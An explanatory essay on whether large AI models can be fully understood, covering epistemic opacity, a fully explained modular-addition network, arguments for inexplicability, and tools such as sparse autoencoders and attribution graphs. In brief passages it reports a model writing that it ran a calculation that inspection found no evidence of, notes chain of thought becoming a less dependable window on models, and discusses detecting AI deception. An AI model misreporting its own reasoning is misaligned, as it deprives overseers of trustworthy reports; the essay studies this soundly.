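# Can AI systems be fully understood in human terms, and do they need to be?

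## What full understanding of an AI system would mean

The AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks, which are very large calculations whose details are set by an automatic training process rather than written line by line by a programmer. Hundreds of millions of people rely on these systems, yet nobody can fully explain how a large one works. Even computer scientists struggle to understand why a system produces a certain output for a given input (Beisbart, 2026, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*). Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers disagree about how much it can explain, and how much it must explain before people can safely deploy AI. The answers depend in large part on what "understanding" means, and people use the word in quite different ways.

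### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The arithmetic is long but simple. The model first converts the text into lists of numbers. Each layer then multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters, adds up the results, applies a few simple functions, and passes the output to the next layer.

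Before training, the model's parameters are random, so its predictions are useless. Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times. The training program feeds in some text and compares the model's prediction with the word that came next. It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the parameter accordingly. Later rounds apply the same kind of step to other goals, such as producing answers that human raters prefer. No one chooses the value of any particular parameter.

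In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI systems as "grown more than designed". Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic, uses nearly the same words in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He contrasts a language model with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

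The makers don't understand the system even though they have every parameter on disk and can record every intermediate number, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. A line in the delivery app's code usually has a name and a purpose that its author could state, but a parameter is just a number like 0.0173, and it means something only in combination with a great many others.

Researchers therefore look for larger units. They start with the activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training, activations change with each input. A feature is a pattern in the activations that tracks some property of the input, such as whether the text is in French. Most neurons, the network's smallest computing units, respond to many unrelated things, so a feature usually can't be found by looking at a single neuron. Anthropic's *Interpretability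 info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which seldom mean anything alone. One proposed explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one step of the computation. In Amodei's example, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that studies internal parts like these and how they produce a model's behaviour.

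Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside the model and for the thing in the world that the pattern tracks. This ambiguity causes some confusion. Someone can know that a model represents which language a text is in without knowing which activations represent it.

### Four depths of insight

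Behavioural evidence, meaning what people learn from a model's outputs and actions alone, gives the shallowest understanding of it. Such evidence takes little effort to gather and is available for any model. But two models can give identical answers on every test even though one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut. Barez and colleagues stress that the difference may show only when the shortcut fails in use.

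Many current models also write out reasoning, called chain of thought, while working towards an answer. This text is closer to the process, since much of what these models can do depends on it, but it is still an output and can diverge from the model's computation. Fortune (2025) quotes the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson on a model that wrote that it had run a calculation, although his team, using tools for looking inside the model, found "no evidence at all" that it had. Pachocki, whose company has relied heavily on reading chain of thought, reports that it is becoming a less dependable guide to the process, partly because newer models are much more capable without writing their reasoning out.

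Partial transparency means understanding some, but not all, of a model's internal workings or reasoning. The Dallas circuit, for example, shows part of what happens inside the network. A finding like that can be correct and still mislead, because another pathway that nobody has found may contribute to the same answer.

Full mechanistic understanding is an account of all of a model's internal computation that a person can follow and use to predict its behaviour on new inputs. The more complete an account is, the harder it tends to be to follow. A printout of every parameter covers everything but is impossible for anyone to follow, while "It predicts the next word" is easy to follow but leaves out nearly everything. It is hard to know whether any account can be both complete and understandable.

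### Prediction, explanation and control

People want to understand AI systems for different purposes, and they can have one benefit of understanding, such as prediction, without the others. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its track record gives people good reason to believe its next answer even if they don't know how it arrives at one, as long as the next protein is like the earlier ones.

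Explanation is most useful for cases unlike those already seen. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this error. Identifying the label as the part of the image that mattered helped little, because it didn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons inside CLIP that responded to both pictures and written text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other objects and labels.

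Controlling a system is also different from explaining it. Anthropic once amplified a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The researchers could do this without a full account of the feature's downstream effects. Training is the most familiar case of control without explanation. Barez and colleagues also warn that finding a mechanism, and confirming that it causes a behaviour, does not guarantee a reliable way to change the behaviour, because other parts of the network may compensate when someone disables the mechanism.

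"Do we understand this model?" is a poor question unless we specify what the understanding is for. Williams and colleagues go further and argue that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts. They say researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers had terms for this problem before language models existed. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly everything about the process that bears on whether and why to believe its result. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

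A process can be opaque to someone because they haven't yet learned how it works or because they are unable to. A car engine is opaque to a driver who has never opened the bonnet, but a course in mechanics would fix that. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro explains that ordinary opacity depends on a person's state of knowledge, which can improve until nothing is left to learn. He explains that essential opacity depends on fixed capacities, so for some people and some processes, opacity cannot fall below a certain level. He also argues that opacity comes in degrees, which means that study can reduce it even where it can never remove it.

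Humphreys held that computer simulations in science are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Scientists at least write the rules that a simulation follows, which they do not do for a language model. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, observes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a model's output while the model is producing it, and doubts that they can always do so afterwards.

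Whether that opacity is essential depends on what counts as "relevant". If every multiplication counts, then a large model is essentially opaque to us, but so is a big spreadsheet, and the question becomes trivial. Humphreys allows that relevance can vary between people, since one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too obvious to count. Kästner and Crook add that relevance depends on a person's goals, so a system doing low-stakes work may have fewer relevant elements. People who hope to understand neural networks completely want a description that is coarser than a record of each multiplication and short enough to grasp, but that leaves out nothing that matters. Researchers have come very close to finding one for at least one small network.

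### A network that researchers have almost completely explained

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again at twelve. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and it works the same way with any other number in place of twelve. Modulo 113, for instance, 100 + 50 = 37, since 150 is 37 more than 113.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models, to add modulo 113. The network received two numbers, a and b, and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at first it only memorised the training pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs climbed to nearly 100%, so it had evidently learned some general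 method that the researchers had not specified.

The method works like adding hours on a clock. Each hour is an angle of 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is 270 degrees and five hours is 150. The sum is 420 degrees, which is a full turn of 360 plus 60, or two o'clock. Adding angles handles the wrap-around automatically because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

The network does this on a dial with 113 marks. It turns the number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Here 2π is one full turn, and k is a whole number that sets how many times the hand goes round the dial as a runs from 0 to 113. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical position of the hand's tip. It does the same for b. Its middle layers then combine the two positions into the position for a + b, using identities that many people meet at school:

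cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last step scores each candidate answer c by computing cos(w(a+b−c)). On the dial, this turns the hand back by c. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the hand points to zero, which happens only when c is the right answer.

A single dial would leave little margin between right and wrong answers, because some wrong answers put the hand very close to zero. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

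Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by substitution, and the results supported it. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines at one of the five frequencies. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the formula, the error, already tiny, rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much worse, while removing everything except the five cut it by 70%.

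This is about as close to a full explanation of a trained network as anyone has come. It covers every step from input to output for all 12,769 possible questions, and a patient reader can work through it by hand. The network also still works well when the explanation's formulas replace the parts they describe. However, 79 neurons fit the formula less well, and the five dials account for only 95% of the variation in the network's scores. A strict critic could add that a formula that outperforms the network doesn't quite describe it, and researchers have since debated whether rival descriptions fit networks like this one equally well.

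The larger reservation is the network's size. From the dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give, it has about 227,000 parameters, so a model with a trillion would be more than four million times as big. Understanding even this network took a great deal of manual work, and they caution that larger models use more and bigger circuits on much harder tasks. Addition modulo 113 is also a different kind of task from writing a tactful letter. It has a short exact solution, in concepts that mathematicians already had, and the network turned out to use that solution. Nobody knows whether there is a comparably short account of how a model writes the letter. Such an account might need features that match no human concept. A human concept could mean a distinction that people already have or, more broadly, one that they could learn.

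### Three questions and four positions

Full mechanistic understanding of a large model raises three separate questions: whether it is possible, whether people need it before they can safely deploy the model, and whether it would be worth having whatever the answer on safety. One reason it might be worth having, which Barez and colleagues mention, is that a model trained on chess or Go may have found things no player knows, and people could learn them by working out how it plays.

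Four positions dominate the debate:

- Machine intelligence is only partly explicable in human concepts, so researchers will go on finding local mechanisms while the whole escapes them.
- Neural networks can be understood completely, because every number in them is open to inspection and better methods will reduce the whole to parts that people can follow.
- Partial understanding is enough to deploy AI, provided that people combine it with testing, monitoring and other safeguards.
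- Full understanding must come before powerful AI, because any part of such a system that nobody can explain might hide a catastrophic failure.

These four positions are better seen as answers to two questions, whether full understanding is possible and whether it is necessary, and a person can combine them. Barez and colleagues call researchers who work towards a complete account "ambitious" and those who pursue immediate safety uses without one "pragmatic", but an ambitious researcher may well think deployment can go ahead in the meantime. Anyone who believes that full understanding is out of reach and also that it has to come first should conclude that nobody ought to build powerful AI out of neural networks.

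## The case that machine intelligence is only partly explicable in human concepts

In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki starts from the point that AI is grown more than designed and argues that people can only partly understand it. As in neuroscience, he writes, researchers can find "little mechanisms" inside a trained system, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand".

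This is a report from someone who trains these systems, and he doesn't offer it as a proof. He calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and he finds the results harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise any time soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. This leaves open the possibility that people will understand much more later.

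Pachocki adds that machine intelligence comes from "a fundamentally different process" than human intelligence. He uses this point more to argue about values than about concepts. A machine, he says, might not hold human principles by default, or might extend them to new situations in ways no person would. This makes him more cautious. He argues that confidence in safety should limit how far companies scale their systems, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards.

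### The argument from origin

Why should a different origin put a machine's thinking beyond human description? One can set out the argument like this:

1. Human concepts took shape in creatures with human bodies, human senses and a human social life.
2. Training keeps whatever internal distinctions help a model to predict text or earn reward.
3. Nothing in the training procedure requires those distinctions to match human concepts.
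4. So a trained model probably uses some distinctions for which people have no concept.

The premises are plausible, but they show only that a mismatch is possible. Two students often solve a sum the same way, though nothing forces them to, because the method is a good one. The network that learned to add modulo 113 had no body or social life, and nobody required it to use trigonometry, yet it learned a method that mathematicians already knew. To show that mismatches are probable, the argument needs some reason to expect them.

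One objection is that people understand human brains poorly too, as Pachocki's comparison with neuroscience implies, so a foreign origin may not be what makes a mind hard to explain. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people can't say how they recognise a face. He also cites experiments in which split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, made up reasons for things they had already done. He concludes that every sufficiently complex intelligence is partly unexplainable, which would mean that its origin matters little.

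A defender of the argument can fairly reply that people explain one another without knowing anything about neurons. They can say, for example, that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain. This works because both people share concepts like "rain" and "umbrella", and nobody can assume that a machine shares them too. So the objection shows that a network's origin isn't what makes it hard to take apart, but its origin might still prevent people from explaining it the way they explain each other.

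The other, more damaging objection is that language models learn mostly from text people wrote, and predicting that text well requires making many of the distinctions its writers made. A model that couldn't tell a promise from a threat would be bad at predicting what comes next. Premise 3 is therefore true but misleading, because the training data make a match with human concepts more likely, even though the training procedure doesn't require one.

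Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue at length in *Xeno-Interpretability* that alien concepts are possible, but even they expect training on human text to produce a large overlap with human concepts. They think later training may reduce that overlap. In one experiment they cite, AI agents that had learned human language were then trained to succeed at a task, and their messages drifted away from ordinary language while remaining useful to each other. The effect could be stronger when models train to cooperate with one another, since a message then only has to be useful to another model. Odd messages don't prove odd concepts, because two engineers can use a private shorthand and still be thinking about an ordinary pump. But this objection weakens as rewards make up more of a model's training and human text makes up less.

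### Xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for an internal distinction that a model represents and uses, but for which people have no adequate concept. They compare it with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat. A system can also be alien in weaker ways that people can still describe. It might be far cleverer than people, have goals no person has, or propose a hypothesis that no scientist would have thought of but any scientist could follow once it was written down.

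Their definitions use three sets. M contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them, such as whether a text is in French. X is what remains when H is taken out of M:

X = M \ H

If X is empty, people have a concept for everything the model represents. The definitions don't settle whether it is empty.

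Pierucci and colleagues then argue mathematically that possible distinctions far outnumber human descriptions. A model's state here means all its activations at one point in its computation. They define a property as any set of states, which could be the states in which the model is processing French or an arbitrary collection with nothing in common.

If activations could take any value on a continuous scale, there would be infinitely many states. Each property of these states corresponds to a subset of them, and Georg Cantor proved that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. It follows that the properties could not all be put in a list, even an endless one. Descriptions can all be listed, starting with the shortest, because each is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet. There would therefore be more properties than descriptions, and some properties would have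 no description.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number N of possible states. Each property corresponds to a set of those states, which makes 2^N properties. Any property can in principle be described by listing its states, but most of those lists are far too long to use. Even ten neurons that can only be on or off have 1,024 states and about 10^308 properties. There are only about 10^143 strings of a hundred letters and spaces, far too few to give each property its own description.

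The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to ten coins on a table. They also have 1,024 arrangements of heads and tails, and about 10^308 properties, nearly all of which would take more than a hundred characters to state. This doesn't mean the coins have alien concepts. The argument proves that any physical system with enough states has hard-to-describe distinctions, but it leaves open whether a model uses any of them. Pierucci and colleagues concede this, writing that most of these properties need not mean anything to the model and that only experiments can show whether trained models have representations outside human concepts.

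Another problem with the infinite version is that a real model can't use a property that has no finite description. The model's parameters compute every distinction it uses, and the file that stores them is a finite description. Counting subsets doesn't show whether a distinction has a description short and meaningful enough for a person to grasp, which is what matters.

The more useful part of the framework separates locating a representation from saying what it means, two tasks that researchers often do together. A researcher might find a pattern of activations that recurs across many prompts, strengthen or suppress it, and get the same change in behaviour each time, without knowing what the pattern stands for. Geneticists are often in this position with a stretch of DNA that affects some trait. Pierucci and colleagues would count a pattern as a candidate xeno-representation if it recurs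 reliably, if intervening on it has a specific effect, and if every attempt to label it gives a weak or unstable answer.

They imagine, for instance, a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, for music that seems about to resolve and then doesn't, and for an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the feature might track something more exact that has no name. All their examples are invented, and they have not yet found a xeno-representation in a real model.

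They offer an explanation for why nobody else has found a xeno-representation. With most methods, researchers start from a concept they already have, such as truthfulness, and look for a pattern that matches it. Even when a method needs no starting concept, researchers tend to judge it by whether they can label what it finds. Repeatedly finding familiar concepts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that everything inside a model is familiar. This argument weakens the evidence against xeno-representations, but it provides no evidence that they exist.

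A failure to label something also would not show that people could never understand it. H depends on the concepts "available to human interpreters", and people acquire new concepts. A distinction could move from X to H once somebody had studied it for long enough, and Pierucci and colleagues hope this will sometimes happen.

### The argument from size

Even if X is empty for some large model, so that every feature in it matches a concept people already have, the model might be beyond our understanding because it has so many features, which interact in so many ways. Similarly, someone can know what every word in a country's tax code means and have no idea how much tax a particular company owes. Neither the argument from origin nor the xeno-representation framework would give a reason to think that such a model is beyond our understanding.

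AI systems are hard to understand even though researchers already have every parameter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this a "strange paradox" in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise attributes the limit on prediction mostly to how hard the systems are to understand.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that being only partly explicable is normal for complex systems, which consist of a huge number of parts with many weak connections. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by following each molecule of air. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, they suggest, engineers could probably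 have built a much smaller model to begin with. They also worry that a summary would leave out edge cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, and they are often where the risks are.

A paragraph is too strict a standard, though, since nobody's understanding of an airliner fits in one either. An explanation of how something works also doesn't have to repeat everything stored in it. The description "names in alphabetical order, each with a number" explains a phone book of any length. Part of what a language model stores is presumably like this. If the model looks up the capital of Texas the same way it looks up the capital of Peru, one explanation might cover both, along with thousands of other facts.

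The argument is much stronger for abilities that consist of many special cases, each with its own small mechanism. If tact works this way, a complete account of how a model writes a tactful letter might be nearly as long as the model itself. Nobody knows how much of a large model consists of such special cases rather than being like the phone book.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to try to understand AI, but from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons and circuits. Kästner and Crook draw a different lesson from complex systems. They agree that studying a network piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole. But biologists have faced the same problem with living things and have developed coordinated strategies for working out how the parts fit together, which Kästner and Crook think AI researchers can use too. Both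 sides appeal to the life sciences, where biologists have explained a great deal about how cells work but still can't give a complete account of one.

### Accuracy against comprehensibility

Yampolskiy tries to show that fully explaining AI to humans is sometimes impossible, not just difficult. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that no explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

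He gives the example of a network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred, with all the network's parameters, would be accurate but useless. An explanation that mentioned the two most important facts would be easy to follow, but the other 98 also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different.

To argue that this dilemma is sometimes inescapable, Yampolskiy compares explanation to compressing a file without losing information. There are 2^N strings of N zeros and ones but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them. He argues that some decisions likewise have no explanation simpler than the full calculation. This argument has the same weakness as the coin example. It shows that some strings can't be shortened, but not that the decisions of trained networks resemble those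 strings, and a network trained on data full of regularities is very different from a random string.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. He argues that if decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. He admits that this correspondence need not preserve what the decisions are about. But every decision a network makes has a finite derivation, which is the record of the arithmetic that produced it. That record may be impossible to follow, but it exists, so Gödel's theorem adds no obstacle here beyond the problem of size.

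Yampolskiy's more down-to-earth argument is that people may lack the ability to follow a full explanation. A parent who tells a five-year-old where babies come from leaves out DNA, and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, might have to simplify in the same way for adults. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine could hold a trillion. Yampolskiy restricts his strongest claims to superintelligent systems acting in new and unrestricted settings, and accepts that people can fully understand a program that plays noughts and crosses.

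Even so, Yampolskiy concludes that no non-trivial explanation is both accurate and understandable, and one of his own examples counts against this. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. That explanation is accurate, and a decent player could follow it, though it explains only why the move is right, not how the program found it. Yampolskiy treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision is correct, whereas full mechanistic understanding requires an account of how the system reached it. People could have either without the other. He later used both impossibility claims in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) to help argue that people may be unable to control advanced AI.

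Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a cleaner version of the trade-off, showing that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some inputs. He measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. If an explanation gave the same output as the model for every input, the two would be the same function and so equally complex.

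This is true, but it follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't establish how complex any actual model is. K(f) can be far smaller than the model's file. For example, if the modular addition network gets every sum right, a single line of code can compute its answers. There is no general method for calculating K, so nobody can simply calculate it for a chatbot. Rao's theorem also guarantees an error on only at least one input, which could be gibberish that nobody will ever type or the one case that matters. He shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs. His results are therefore compatible with people explaining many parts of a model's behaviour well but never finding a simple account of all of it.

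Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the bolder claim that no set of human-readable rules can fully explain a language model. Such a set would amount to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s for which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as "if this, then that". But expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that whatever makes language models better must be the part that rules can't capture.

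The history of expert systems shows only that the rules people wrote by hand were weaker. Yampolskiy observes that one could in principle convert any neural network into a giant tree of "if" statements, which a person could read but not understand. Those rules would be exactly as capable as the network. Cheng could reply that "readable" should mean "understandable", but then the failure of expert systems shows only that nobody had found understandable rules that were equally capable, not that none exist. An explanation also doesn't have to consist of "if" statements. The account of the modular addition network, for example, uses sines and cosines. Cheng still sees value in explaining parts of a model, particularly where the blind spots are most dangerous.

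### Systems that people can predict only by running them

Astronomers can work out where the Earth will be millions of years from now without simulating every day in between. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, argues that most systems allow no such shortcut. In the Wolfram Institute's *Charting a Course for "Complexity"*, he calls a process computationally irreducible when finding out what it will do takes an amount of work that can't be reduced, even for someone who knows all its rules. He has since applied the idea to ordinary software in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026), so it also covers systems that people design.

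In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram looked for irreducibility in very small systems that learn. One kind was a grid in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. He set a goal, such as a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. He then changed the rules of randomly chosen cells, one at a time, and discarded any change that made the result worse. This crude procedure reliably reached the goal. Some solutions were simple, but most were intricate patterns with no visible plan, which just "happen to work". Wolfram could build a neat solution by hand by giving the second rule to a single cell in the right spot, but random changes didn't normally find it.

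He compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, whose pattern has no explanation beyond which stones were available. He expects large neural networks to be similar, with no general explanation of how they work, and he thinks that forcing them to be understandable would take away much of their power.

In some of these grids, the two rules were the logical operations "and" and "exclusive or", which a child can learn in minutes. So if Wolfram is right about the grids, a system can be inexplicable even when every part of it is familiar. But he judged them largely by looking at pictures, and they could have a plan that isn't obvious. The modular addition network would look just as chaotic to someone who hadn't thought of sines and cosines. Wolfram writes that we "can expect" these processes to be irreducible, which is weaker than showing that they are. His grids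 and the modular addition network are both tiny and suggest opposite conclusions, so neither is much of a guide to a large language model.

Wolfram adds that every irreducible system contains pockets that allow shortcuts. Nobody can track all the molecules in a gas, for example, but its temperature and pressure follow simple laws. Large networks may have similar regularities, but these may not involve anything people care about.

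Peter Park's 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability* applies the idea to advanced AI. It argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in some environment is to run it there, and that studying its circuits provides no shortcut. Park cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, which cost $1.6 billion and came nowhere near what he describes as its goal, a causally accurate model of the brain.

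One commenter on the essay gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Another commenter objected that Park's argument "proves much too much", because it would also make people unpredictable, when we predict each other quite well from goals and habits. Irreducibility also concerns prediction more than explanation. The ecologists Park quotes say they can often explain in hindsight what an ecosystem did, even when they could not have foreseen it.

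Park accepted much of this. He had already allowed that rough models of a complex system can make reliable predictions, as long as the predictions aren't very detailed. The remaining disagreement is over whether rough predictions would cover what people most need to know about an AI, such as whether it is deceiving them. The critic who raised the AlphaZero example thinks a few facts about a model's internal workings might be enough to answer that question. Park doubts that anyone could rely on the answer in situations where the model hadn't been tested.

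## The case that neural networks can be understood completely

Park doubted that anyone could safely rely on a few facts about a model when nobody had explained the rest of it. Some interpretability researchers hope to explain the rest. A neural network is at least convenient to experiment on, since researchers can switch off any neuron, rerun the same input and see what changes, as often as they like.

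### Taking a network apart

Chris Olah, who has done this research at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, was one of the first to try to explain all the parts of a network systematically. He and his colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network from 2014 that recognises what is in a picture. Their 2020 essay *Zoom In* proposed that such networks consist of meaningful features joined into circuits that people can follow. Amodei gives the example of a neuron that responds to cars. It takes input from neurons that respond to wheels, and becomes active when there are wheels low down with other signs of a car above them.

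This programme is modelled on reverse engineering. Programmers write software in a language people can read, and another program converts it into the numeric instructions that a computer runs, discarding the names and comments. An engineer who has only those instructions can still work out what the software does by identifying the purpose of one routine, naming it, and using the name to make sense of other routines that depend on it. In a 2021 paper, Nelson Elhage, Olah and colleagues compare their work on language models to this process. The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) quotes the paper in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

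The comparison makes the programme look a little more promising than it is, because the engineer knows that somebody wrote readable source code. Nobody wrote the network, so there may be no readable version to recover. Examples like the car neuron are the main reason to think there is one. Olah and his colleagues also suspected that different networks learn similar features, in which case much of the work on one network would apply to others.

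### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Other neurons in InceptionV1 seemed to make no sense. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the best-known one, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, are a serious obstacle because a circuit that runs through this one could be about cats or cars. When Olah and Amodei turned to language models at Anthropic, they found that the vast majority of neurons were polysemantic.

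The leading explanation was superposition, in which features overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons but has to represent three features. The two activations can be plotted as a point, with the first neuron's value on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The features are arrows of length 1 pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The feature at 120 degrees is −0.5 on the first neuron and 0.87 on the second, so neither neuron stands for any one feature.

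To check whether a feature is present, the network measures how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. If only the 120-degree feature is present, its own reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. But if two features are present at once, each gives a reading of only 0.5, so the scheme works well only when features rarely occur together. Most topics in text rarely do. For example, few sentences mention both volcanoes and divorce law. Larger networks can also represent many more features, because the number of arrows that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

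Mixed neurons don't prove that superposition is happening, though, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. For example, two features could point at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

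If features are arrows, researchers need a way to find them. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes two responses to superposition: extracting the features from a trained network, or designing networks whose features are less likely to overlap. The main tool for extraction is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first.

Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one point inside it. This gives them a list of n numbers, x, for each word or word fragment. The autoencoder converts x into a longer list f, with one entry for each feature it might find, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

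f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

W, V, b and c are the autoencoder's own parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of V is one feature's arrow. Training adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second is a penalty on active features. Without it, the autoencoder could rebuild x from any combination of entries in f. Researchers keep the arrows at a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of f and lengthening the arrows to compensate.

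In the two-neuron example, the penalty favours the right answer. Describing the 120-degree point by its amounts on the two neurons gives a penalty of (0.5 + 0.87)λ = 1.37λ, while describing it as one feature gives a penalty of only λ. The autoencoder isn't given the features, but it tends to find them because describing the data with them gives the lowest penalty. Researchers still have to choose λ and the length of f, and different choices give different lists of features.

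Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages where it is most active, or having an AI model read them, and writing down what the passages have in common. Amodei mentions one feature for literal or figurative hedging and another for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

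A list of features doesn't show how they interact. To trace those interactions, researchers build an attribution graph, which shows how a model got from one prompt to its answer. They first train a variant of the sparse autoencoder to reproduce the output of one of the model's layers, instead of the layer's input. They do this throughout the model and replace the original layers with these variants. They then run the prompt, holding fixed which earlier words the model uses at each point. A feature's contribution to a later feature is then its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The researchers drop the small contributions and draw the rest as a diagram.

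The graph describes the stand-ins, which never match the original layers perfectly, so researchers test the graph on the original model. For example, if a graph correctly shows how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Each graph covers only one prompt, and many attempts don't produce a readable graph.

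### Training networks that are easier to read

Researchers at OpenAI tried the other response to superposition in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. They trained small language models in which nearly all the parameters are zero, so each neuron is connected to only a few others. This leaves far fewer paths to check when tracing a behaviour.

One task was to close quoted text in the programming language Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, single or double. The researchers found a handful of components that did this. Early in the model, one signal recorded that there was a quotation mark and another which kind it was. Later, an attention head, a part of the model that moves information between words, found the opening mark and copied its kind to the end of the text. These components were enough to do the task on their own.

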